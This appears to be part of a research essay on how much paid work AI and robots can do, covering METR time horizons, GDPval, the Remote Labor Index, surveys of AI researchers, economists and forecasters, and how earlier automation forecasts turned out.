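The number of people required depends heavily on how often robots fail. In March, Xiaomi's robot completed one operation every 76 seconds. If it still works at that pace, a 98% success rate means about one failure an hour. If each failure takes a person five minutes to fix, one person could look after about 12 robots, compared with two or three at a 90% success rate. A billion such robots would need about 80 million attendants on duty at any time with a 98% success rate, and about 4 million with a 99.9% rate.

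## How much paid work AI can do so far

Much paid work doesn't require a robot, because workers such as accountants, translators and programmers mostly produce files and messages, which AI can already produce. Estimates of how much of this work AI does well enough to use range from almost none to well over half, largely because the researchers chose different tasks and defined success differently.

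### METR's time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents attempt each task six times, and software scores the results. METR then fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

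A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. On an earlier set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely hand over the tasks at which it always succeeds if they knew which ones those were, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

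The table's figures are from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the one for Claude Mythos Preview, which is from the Faster, Please! newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
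| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours.

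The longest horizons are the least certain. METR needs tasks that a model fails at to find the point where it starts to fail, and the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also affect long horizons more. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

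The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the figures for how long tasks take people, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But a steady doubling time doesn't imply steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

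In November 2026 METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), but AI models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

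### From test tasks to the office

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions. The people it times are new to each project, so they resemble a freelancer on the first day more than an employee who knows the code and the customers. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that few of the tasks penalize mistakes and none requires working with anyone else. He concludes that the horizons are almost no help in judging whether AI will soon replace office workers. This goes too far, since programmers are paid for well-defined tasks, but the horizons can't be assumed to hold for other jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen.

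Even in programming and AI research, AI agents perform much worse at work than tests suggest. Naam used internal company data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from differences in how long people take to do the tasks. An expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster than the people METR pays, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, people wanted these tasks done, so they are better evidence about paid work than a test that software can mark.

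### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on assignments from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or building a financial spreadsheet. Professionals in the same field compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model equalled or beat the expert just under half the time. According to Epoch AI, by early 2026 GPT-5.2 was on par with the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better.

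OpenAI has since developed a version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on this version, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The gain alone doesn't show how often the model matches a professional.

The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, produced very different results from GDPval. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. Reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, a month after GDPval came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a lot since then, so this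 figure is now more useful for comparison with GDPval than as a measure of what AI can do.

The two tests differ mainly in the work they assign. GDPval assignments take an expert about seven hours on average, and most call for a document, a spreadsheet or slides. The freelance projects take about four times as long on average, and many require several kinds of file that have to fit together, such as architectural floor plans that match a 3D model. If a project has ten parts and an AI does each one acceptably 70% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 3% of the time. An AI that reviewers rate nearly as good as a professional on single parts could therefore fail almost every project when they judge the whole.

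Neither test covers a whole job. GDPval supplies the instructions and background files, but much of a consultant's work is finding out what the client wants. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and its online freelance projects aren't typical of paid work in general.

### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers far more occupations. The MIT FutureTech researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of tasks for each occupation and kept the roughly 63% on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned these tasks into short written assignments, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being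 told that AI had written them. The study has 60,845 ratings so far, covering 6,648 tasks.

An answer that scores 7 is "minimally sufficient", meaning a manager could use it without edits and it would only just meet the requirements.

| Quality without edits | Share of answers, all models | Projected share for the best models by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least minimally sufficient (7 to 9) | 60% | 88% to 97% |
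| At least as good as an average worker's (8 or 9) | 50% | 85% to 96% |
| Better than an average worker's (9) | 27% | 78% to 91% |

For an employer, the value of a 90% success rate depends on how easy it is to spot the failures. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour, and someone has to check every AI answer and redo the bad ones. If a check takes 5 minutes, the average task needs 11 minutes of human work, which saves more than 80% of the time. If a check takes 45 minutes, because someone has to look up every legal citation, the average task needs 51 minutes and the firm saves only 15%. Where a mistake could kill a patient or lose a lawsuit, even a quick check may not be enough.

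The ranges in the projection reflect differences in task length, but length affects success much less here than in METR's tests. When a task takes ten times as long, a success rate of 60% falls to about 53%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculate from METR's data, it would fall to about 34%. They think the kind of work probably explains the difference, because METR's tasks have definite solutions and many office tasks don't. Their test method could also contribute, because the models wrote at most 700 words and the raters read the answers but didn't have to use them. A plan for a week-long project can therefore be rated well and still fail when someone carries it out.

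Because the slope is flat, Mertens and colleagues compare AI progress to a rising tide, which lifts performance on short and long tasks together. The flat slope also makes the speed of progress depend heavily on how it is measured. The length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure changes in the success rate, and employers should too because they pay for the failures. On a nearly flat curve, a tiny improvement in the success rate looks like a huge increase in task length.

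The projection for 2030 assumes that AI keeps improving at the pace of 2024 and 2025. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound, because developers may find it too expensive to keep adding computing power. The projection also covers only the written part of each job. AI did best in installation, maintenance and repair, where 69% of its answers were at least minimally sufficient, but it only answered written questions about repairs and did no physical work.

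### What firms do with AI

To use these abilities, firms must give AI the right information and access, which the tests usually supply. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services, and by August 2025 nearly 10% had. The Bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, which raised the share, so the old and new figures aren't directly comparable. Under both versions, a bakery that uses a chatbot to write one advertisement counts as much as a bank that uses AI to process every loan.

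Surveys of larger companies give higher figures. In the consultancy McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit. Both figures come from managers, and few of them can know exactly how much profit AI has added, but the gap between the figures is too large to dismiss.

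Software is a good place to look for AI's effect on output, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves public records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI has raised coding activity far more than it has raised the number of software releases. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If writing code takes a third of the work behind a release, even instant code would raise the number of releases by only half. Counting lines of code will overstate the benefit, though counting releases could understate it, since some of the extra code may improve existing products or appear in later releases.

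Time horizons leave out cost. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which AI achieves more than people for the same money and above which it achieves less. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of work on each 1% gain in speed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each made the training only 1% to 1.5% faster. On budgets above $3,300, people would have been better value than all six models, though newer models may do better.

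### Why a list of tasks is not a job

In February 2026 a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand over three pieces of real work to AI tools. The first was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. Claude Code quickly built a working site, but many of the site's predictions were wrong. The second was to write an article from data the researcher supplied. After about forty comments on Claude's drafts, the researcher still preferred to start again. The third was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes.

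The researcher gave AI even odds of doing the first task by late 2027, the third by mid-2028 and the second by around the start of 2029, but didn't expect to lose the job by then. When AI takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others, including some that nobody had thought of as separate tasks. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for example, the host would still have to listen to the answers and ask good follow-up questions. Someone who judges a job only by its most visible task will therefore predict too early a date for when AI can do the job.

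Later models haven't yet overcome this problem. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on real Epoch AI tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard the organization sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the top two scores on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities.

The best counterargument is that AI is improving so quickly that workers will soon run out of tasks to move to. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. If AI gets better at everything at once, as the rising-tide pattern suggests, it will be improving at follow-up questions while the podcast host is still learning to rely on asking them. The Epoch AI researcher largely agrees and expects the last bottlenecks to disappear within a few years after 2029.

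But the reply depends on how fast AI improves at messy work, and Naam finds that it has improved at tasks inside OpenAI much more slowly than the forecasts implied. The test-based estimate is 33 times as long as his 16 minutes, so agents would need about five doublings in task length to reach it. That would take 20 months if the length doubled every four months, as it may have in METR's tests since 2024, and five years if it doubled once a year. Agents could then do tasks that take a person a full working day, but would still fail at one in five of them.

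## What surveys of researchers, economists and forecasters find

Robot counts and test scores measure progress so far, but estimating how long the rest will take requires judgment. Several organizations have asked researchers, economists and practised forecasters for their estimates. The typical date for general AI or full automation ranges from 2032 to 2098, depending on the group and the question. The widest gap is between answers from people in the same profession.

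### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Grace and colleagues combined their answers and found a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines can do every occupation.

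| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, as reported by Portfolio. The paper was published in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024. By early 2026 the longest time horizon in METR's tests had grown more than 20-fold, so the same people might well give earlier dates now.

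Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. Forecasts for the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers may have learned something important that these tasks don't cover, but a change of mood would produce the same pattern.

### Testing explanations for the 69-year gap

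Grace and colleagues asked for every date in two formats. Half the respondents got three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The others got three periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL in the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, and estimated the chance that the event would happen within each. People who got periods gave much later forecasts, with even odds of HLMI in 34 years, compared with 17 years for people who got probabilities.

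The format doesn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, however, because the gap appears in both. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, lists the raw answers:

| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
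| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Differences between the people in the two groups can't explain it either, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

The HLMI group's assumption of undisrupted science probably doesn't fully explain why it gave higher odds than the FAOL group. On average, the HLMI group gave HLMI a 35% chance within 20 years, and the FAOL group gave FAOL a 12% chance. Even if a disruption ruled out full automation entirely, the FAOL group would have to think it about 65% likely to bring 35% down to 12%, and it is hard to believe that AI researchers typically expect such a disruption by 2043.

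That leaves the wording and the preliminary questions about particular jobs. Someone who has just tried to think of the last job machines will learn may base their date for full automation on that job, while someone who reads "every task" may think of ordinary tasks. This seems the most plausible explanation, and AI Impacts could test it by leaving out the preliminary questions for half of the FAOL group.

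If it is right, the later date may deserve more weight, because full automation depends on the hardest jobs. But people who focus on one hard job may forget that an AI able to do all the others, including AI research, could help automate it.

Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had advanced toward human level since they began working in it, then extending that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because the last area to reach human level will do so later than the median one. The calculation also ignores any acceleration, which would bring the date forward.

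Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI as machines that can do every task, so the gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation is puzzling. Some accounts make the gap look less puzzling than it is. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe HLMI as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and full automation would be expected to come later than that.

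### Two camps behind one date

The 2116 date is also fragile because it averages two groups of respondents. When Adamczewski plotted the chance each respondent gave to FAOL by 2080 or by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%.

As an extreme example of how this affects the combined date, suppose 49 of 100 respondents are certain that machines will be able to do every job by 2080, and the other 51 are certain that this won't happen before 2500. The average probability reaches 49% in 2080 and does not pass 50% before 2500. If two of the 51 switch to the earlier date, it passes 50% in 2080. Real answers are less extreme, but the same effect may be one reason the FAOL date moves so much between survey rounds.

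Some survey questions give respondents a probability and ask how many years it will take for an event to become that likely. For a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years in 2016. The median in 2023 was 70 years, which moved the date from 2116 to 2093.

The HLMI and FAOL forecasts are also much closer together at low probabilities than at high ones. In the 2023 round, the estimated chance of arrival reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, a gap of ten years. It reached 80% in 2110 and 2843, a gap of 733 years. The difference between the forecasts therefore matters less to someone who wants to know whether full automation deserves attention in the next few decades than to someone who wants a most likely date.

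Adamczewski prefers a range to a single year. Combining the two questions and taking medians, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents disagreed much more than this range suggests. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Who answers the invitations

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% the year before. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

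A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In the forum thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked how large the bias might be and suggested a threefold difference in response rates as an example. If half of the respondents expect HLMI before 2047, but people who expect this are three times as likely to reply as everyone else, then only a quarter of all researchers expect it.

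AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think the bias is much smaller. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered a question reached the end. Much of this defence concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, but one finding also affects the forecast dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher. They expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier.

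The underrepresentation of staff from leading AI companies may matter more. AI Impacts recruits people who have published at certain conferences, and these companies now publish less there. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from companies and universities, in which the academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the difference, but they suggest that a sample with more company staff would give earlier dates.

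### Economists on slow, moderate and rapid progress

While AI Impacts asks what machines could do, Karger and colleagues asked how those capabilities would affect the American economy. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public, and published the results in March 2026. All respondents forecast growth and employment, then did so again under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030.

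| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | AI reviews the literature like a capable doctoral student | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | Research that took years takes months or days |
| Freelance programming | AI does half of the jobs that take a person a day | It does almost all jobs that take five days | It outperforms every freelancer |
| Robots | They unload dishwashers in some homes | They wash dishes as fast as people | They can assist in any home or factory |

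AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not anyone uses it. Economists on average gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined chance of 61%.

Yet when respondents did not assume any scenario, the median forecast in all five groups was growth of 2.5% a year. That is somewhat above the usual official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2%, and about a twelfth of the 30% that economists call explosive. Economists' reasons for not forecasting faster growth included slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the gradual effects of earlier technologies.

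In the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists still expect annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050. Growth at that rate from 2030 to 2050 would double the economy and leave it about a fifth larger than growth at 2.5% would. The economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, compared with 62% now. The expert groups together attribute only about half of that fall, around 10 million jobs, to AI.

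These forecasts don't directly contradict Binder's much faster growth rates, because the rapid scenario leaves some tasks to people. The economists' 3.5% lies between the two versions of Jones and Tonetti's model. But the scenario describes 2030 and the forecast is for 2050, which gives AI 20 more years to improve. Anyone who still expects 3.5% growth by then must think that some human tasks will take a long time to automate, that adoption will be slow, or that governments will intervene.

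The median also hides a lot of uncertainty. Economists' forecasts are fairly close together when they don't assume a scenario, but they vary considerably when they assume rapid AI progress. The forecasts for the rapid scenario can be tested only if AI advances that fast.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Two economists can forecast different growth because they expect AI to develop differently, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues could compare these two sources of disagreement because they asked for both the probability of each scenario and the growth expected within it.

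Suppose two people agree that growth will be 2% without rapid AI progress and 3.5% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%. Their overall forecasts are 2.15% and 2.75%, a difference of 0.6 points. Suppose instead that they agree on a 30% chance of rapid progress and still expect 2% growth without it, but one thinks growth with it would be 2.5% and the other 10%. Their forecasts are then 2.15% and 4.4%, a difference of 2.25 points. A variance decomposition estimates how much of the spread in a whole sample's forecasts comes from disagreement about the chance of rapid progress and how much from disagreement about its effect on growth.

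Karger and colleagues find that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes comes from differing beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This fits their other results. If the typical economist expects even rapid progress to add only about a percentage point to growth, changing the chance of rapid progress can't change the overall forecast much. They also find that expectations vary more within each group than between groups, so knowing that someone works for an AI company doesn't help much in predicting the growth that person expects.

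By contrast, Karger and colleagues report that Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, has argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast its abilities will advance.

He may be partly right, because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only in 2030. Someone who thinks rapid progress by 2030 would lead to machines that can do everything by 2035 will forecast enormous growth by 2050, far more than someone who thinks progress would level off after 2030. They disagree about the pace of AI, but the decomposition counts this as disagreement about economic effects because both forecasts assume the same scenario. Asking people to assume a particular level of AI in 2040 or 2050 would better separate the two sources of disagreement. Until a survey does this, the finding is better supported for growth in the next few years than for growth in 2050.

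### The expert panel's forecast of its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, the experts and superforecasters both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

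The Institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. This gives the question a definite answer, which is useful because no official body announces AGI, but it requires each expert to predict other experts' opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045. The panel's membership will also have changed a great deal by 2050.

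The delay could be long, because researchers already disagree about the same systems. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, while 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small and defines AGI more loosely than the Institute does, but it shows that some experts can believe AGI already exists while they are still far from a majority.

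The Institute's own description of the event also varies. The main text requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote refers to "the top human performance". Outperforming the best tax lawyer in the country is harder than outperforming one at the 90th percentile, so the choice of threshold could change the forecast by years.

Another answer from the same panel suggests that its members think AI could matter as much as agriculture before most of them would call it AGI. The Institute asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an example of level 8, agriculture of level 9 and the rise of humans of level 10. On average they gave level 9 or 10 a combined chance of 35%, while their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% times 25%). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is an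 average and the second comes from medians.

### Metaculus on AGI and jobs

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make and revise forecasts. In 2023 its median date for the first general AI system was 2039, and in 2025 it was 2031, according to Grace and colleagues. In July 2026 it was October 2032, and the median for a less demanding "weakly general" AI was August 2028. To count as general, a system must pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a model car from instructions. A system could do both and still be unable to do other physical work, such as repairing a lift.

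Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts about American jobs. In October 2026, its forecasters expected total employment to rise 1% by 2027, then to be down 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. They also expected the working week to be nearly two hours shorter by 2035, and the unemployment rate of new graduates to more than double from its 2025 level.

The median forecasts are that general AI will arrive in late 2032 and that about 96% of today's jobs will remain in 2035. Different people may have made the two sets of forecasts, and a median can hide a substantial chance of mass unemployment, which one of the forecasters expects. But both medians could be right if adoption is slow. Another forecaster gives the example of workers who developed photographs. Digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete, yet their number took from 2010 to 2015 to halve. At that pace, an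 occupation would take about 17 years to shrink by 90%.

Metaculus forecasters also expect robots to start affecting employment by 2035. They expect robots to displace some warehouse work, which researchers usually rate as having little exposure to AI because it is physical. Researchers rate teaching as highly exposed, but the forecasters expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs because they think schools and parents will want a person in the classroom.

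### The forecasts side by side

| Event | Condition | Who answered, and when | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI feasible | No major disruption to science | AI authors, October 2023 | 2047 |
| HLMI feasible | No major disruption to science | AI authors, December 2024 | 2042 |
| FAOL feasible | None | AI authors, October 2023 | 2116 |
| FAOL feasible | None | AI authors, December 2024 | 2098 |
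| Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| AGI, loosely defined | None | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | 47% say it exists or will within two years |
| First general AI system | None | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
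| American growth | None | Five groups, published March 2026 | 2.5% a year |
| American growth and labour force in 2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Economists, published March 2026 | 3.5% a year; 55% of adults |
| American employment in 2035 | None | Metaculus, October 2026 | Down 4% |

None of the surveys in the table asks when mines, factories and power plants will actually run without people.

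### What the public and the experts want

People's preferences about the pace of AI matter to the dates because governments could slow it down. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers were about evenly divided when asked what speed of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, as 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. The share who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9% in a year, though 72% wanted more research on AI safety. These answers predate the incidents and pauses of 2026. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but the two samples are too different to show a trend.

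The American public is less hopeful about AI than experts are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and almost 70% of superforecasters. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio describes, found a much wider gap, with 17% of the public and 56% of experts expecting a positive effect. The public in the Institute's surveys usually expects slower AI progress than experts do, so its pessimism doesn't come from expecting faster progress.

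Karger and colleagues asked about policies for dealing with AI's economic effects. Among economists, 72% support retraining workers, 37% support a universal basic income and 14% support guaranteed jobs. The public supports all three. The economists' preference for retraining fits their forecast that more than half of adults will be in the labour force in 2050 even after rapid progress in AI. Retraining helps if AI changes which jobs people do, but it would be useless once machines could do every job better and more cheaply. The economists' limited support for a basic income therefore doesn't show what they would want after full automation.

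### Expertise in AI and expertise in economics

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The limits of their expertise matter more for FAOL than for most of the other questions, because respondents have to judge when machines will be cheaper than people at wiring houses and repairing roofs. That depends on the price of durable robot hands, and a language model researcher may know no more about this than an electrician does.

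Economists know more about how firms adopt machines, but their evidence comes from technologies that replaced some kinds of work and left the rest to people. That evidence would be a poor guide if AI could do every job and a more useful one if it could do only most jobs, so the economists' forecasts are more convincing for the slow and moderate scenarios than for the rapid one.

Employees of AI companies gave the same median growth forecast as economists, 2.5%, even though they see new systems first. They may have thought about bottlenecks and reached the same conclusion, or they may have relied on past growth rates because they don't study the economy. If they relied on past rates, their agreement adds little to the economists' forecast.

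Superforecasters are experts in neither field, but they have a measured record of accuracy. That record mostly covers questions whose answers were known within about a year, so it is weaker evidence of their accuracy on a date as distant as 2047.

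## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting the end of human work for more than sixty years, and many of their deadlines have passed. In the best-known forecast, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the claim to 1965, when it appeared in one of Simon's books, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the sources of many early AI forecasts, traces it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either date.

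Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how extreme the forecast was, because Simon went on to list jobs that people would keep. Simon expected employers to use machines where their advantage was largest and people where it was smallest. A person could then keep a job that a machine could do better, just as a lawyer may employ a typist who types more slowly than the lawyer does. So Simon didn't predict mass unemployment, but he was wrong about what machines would be able to do.

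The rest of the essay has aged much better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that Simon's predictions about the company of 1985 had held up remarkably well. Simon expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their hands and senses, and in walking over rough ground to wherever a job was. Robots still have trouble with manual work and rough ground. Simon predicted well which work would be hardest to automate, but not when machines would be able to do it. Langlois himself forecast that it would continue to make economic sense to build machines that each do something narrow, but language models that write both computer code and wedding speeches are evidence against this.

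Simon and his colleague Allen Newell, also founders of the field, claimed in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that they expected much to change within about ten years.

| Forecaster | Original wording | Made | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell | A computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1957 | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
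| Simon | "any work that a man can do" | 1960 | 1980 | Wrong |
| I.J. Good, mathematician | "an explosive development in science", led by machines | 1962 | 1978 | Wrong |
| Marvin Minsky, AI researcher | AI will be "substantially solved" | 1967 | "Within a generation" | Wrong |

By 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given eight years before.

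### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 a group of activists, economists and scientists sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They wrote that computers and self-regulating machines had produced "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor", and asked the government to guarantee everyone an income. They set no deadline, but American unemployment fell from about 5% that year to 3.5% in 1969. According to Harvard Magazine (2016), the boom of the late 1960s ended the automation scare, and the share of people in work later rose. Much of that rise came from women taking paid jobs, so it is weak evidence about what machines could do.

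Some forecasts from the period are too vague to grade. Symmetrical Data Security (2023), a blog that reposted a 1974 article, quotes the writer Donald Michael's claim that in twenty years most citizens would be unable to understand the "cybernated" world they lived in. Michael didn't explain how to measure this, and some people would say it came true.

Jeremy Rifkin's forecast in his 1995 book "The End of Work" is clearer but not yet due. He expects machines to bring "near automated production" by the middle decades of this century, as quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Let's prepare now for the job apocalypse* (2020). The dot-com boom soon raised the share of American adults in work to a record, which counts against forecasts that work would end in the 1990s but not against Rifkin's.

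### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. People often quote this as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs will disappear. Since 2013, American employers have added more than 20 million jobs.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations. They classed an occupation as high risk if the model gave it more than a 70% chance of being automatable. They wrote that these occupations might be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take.

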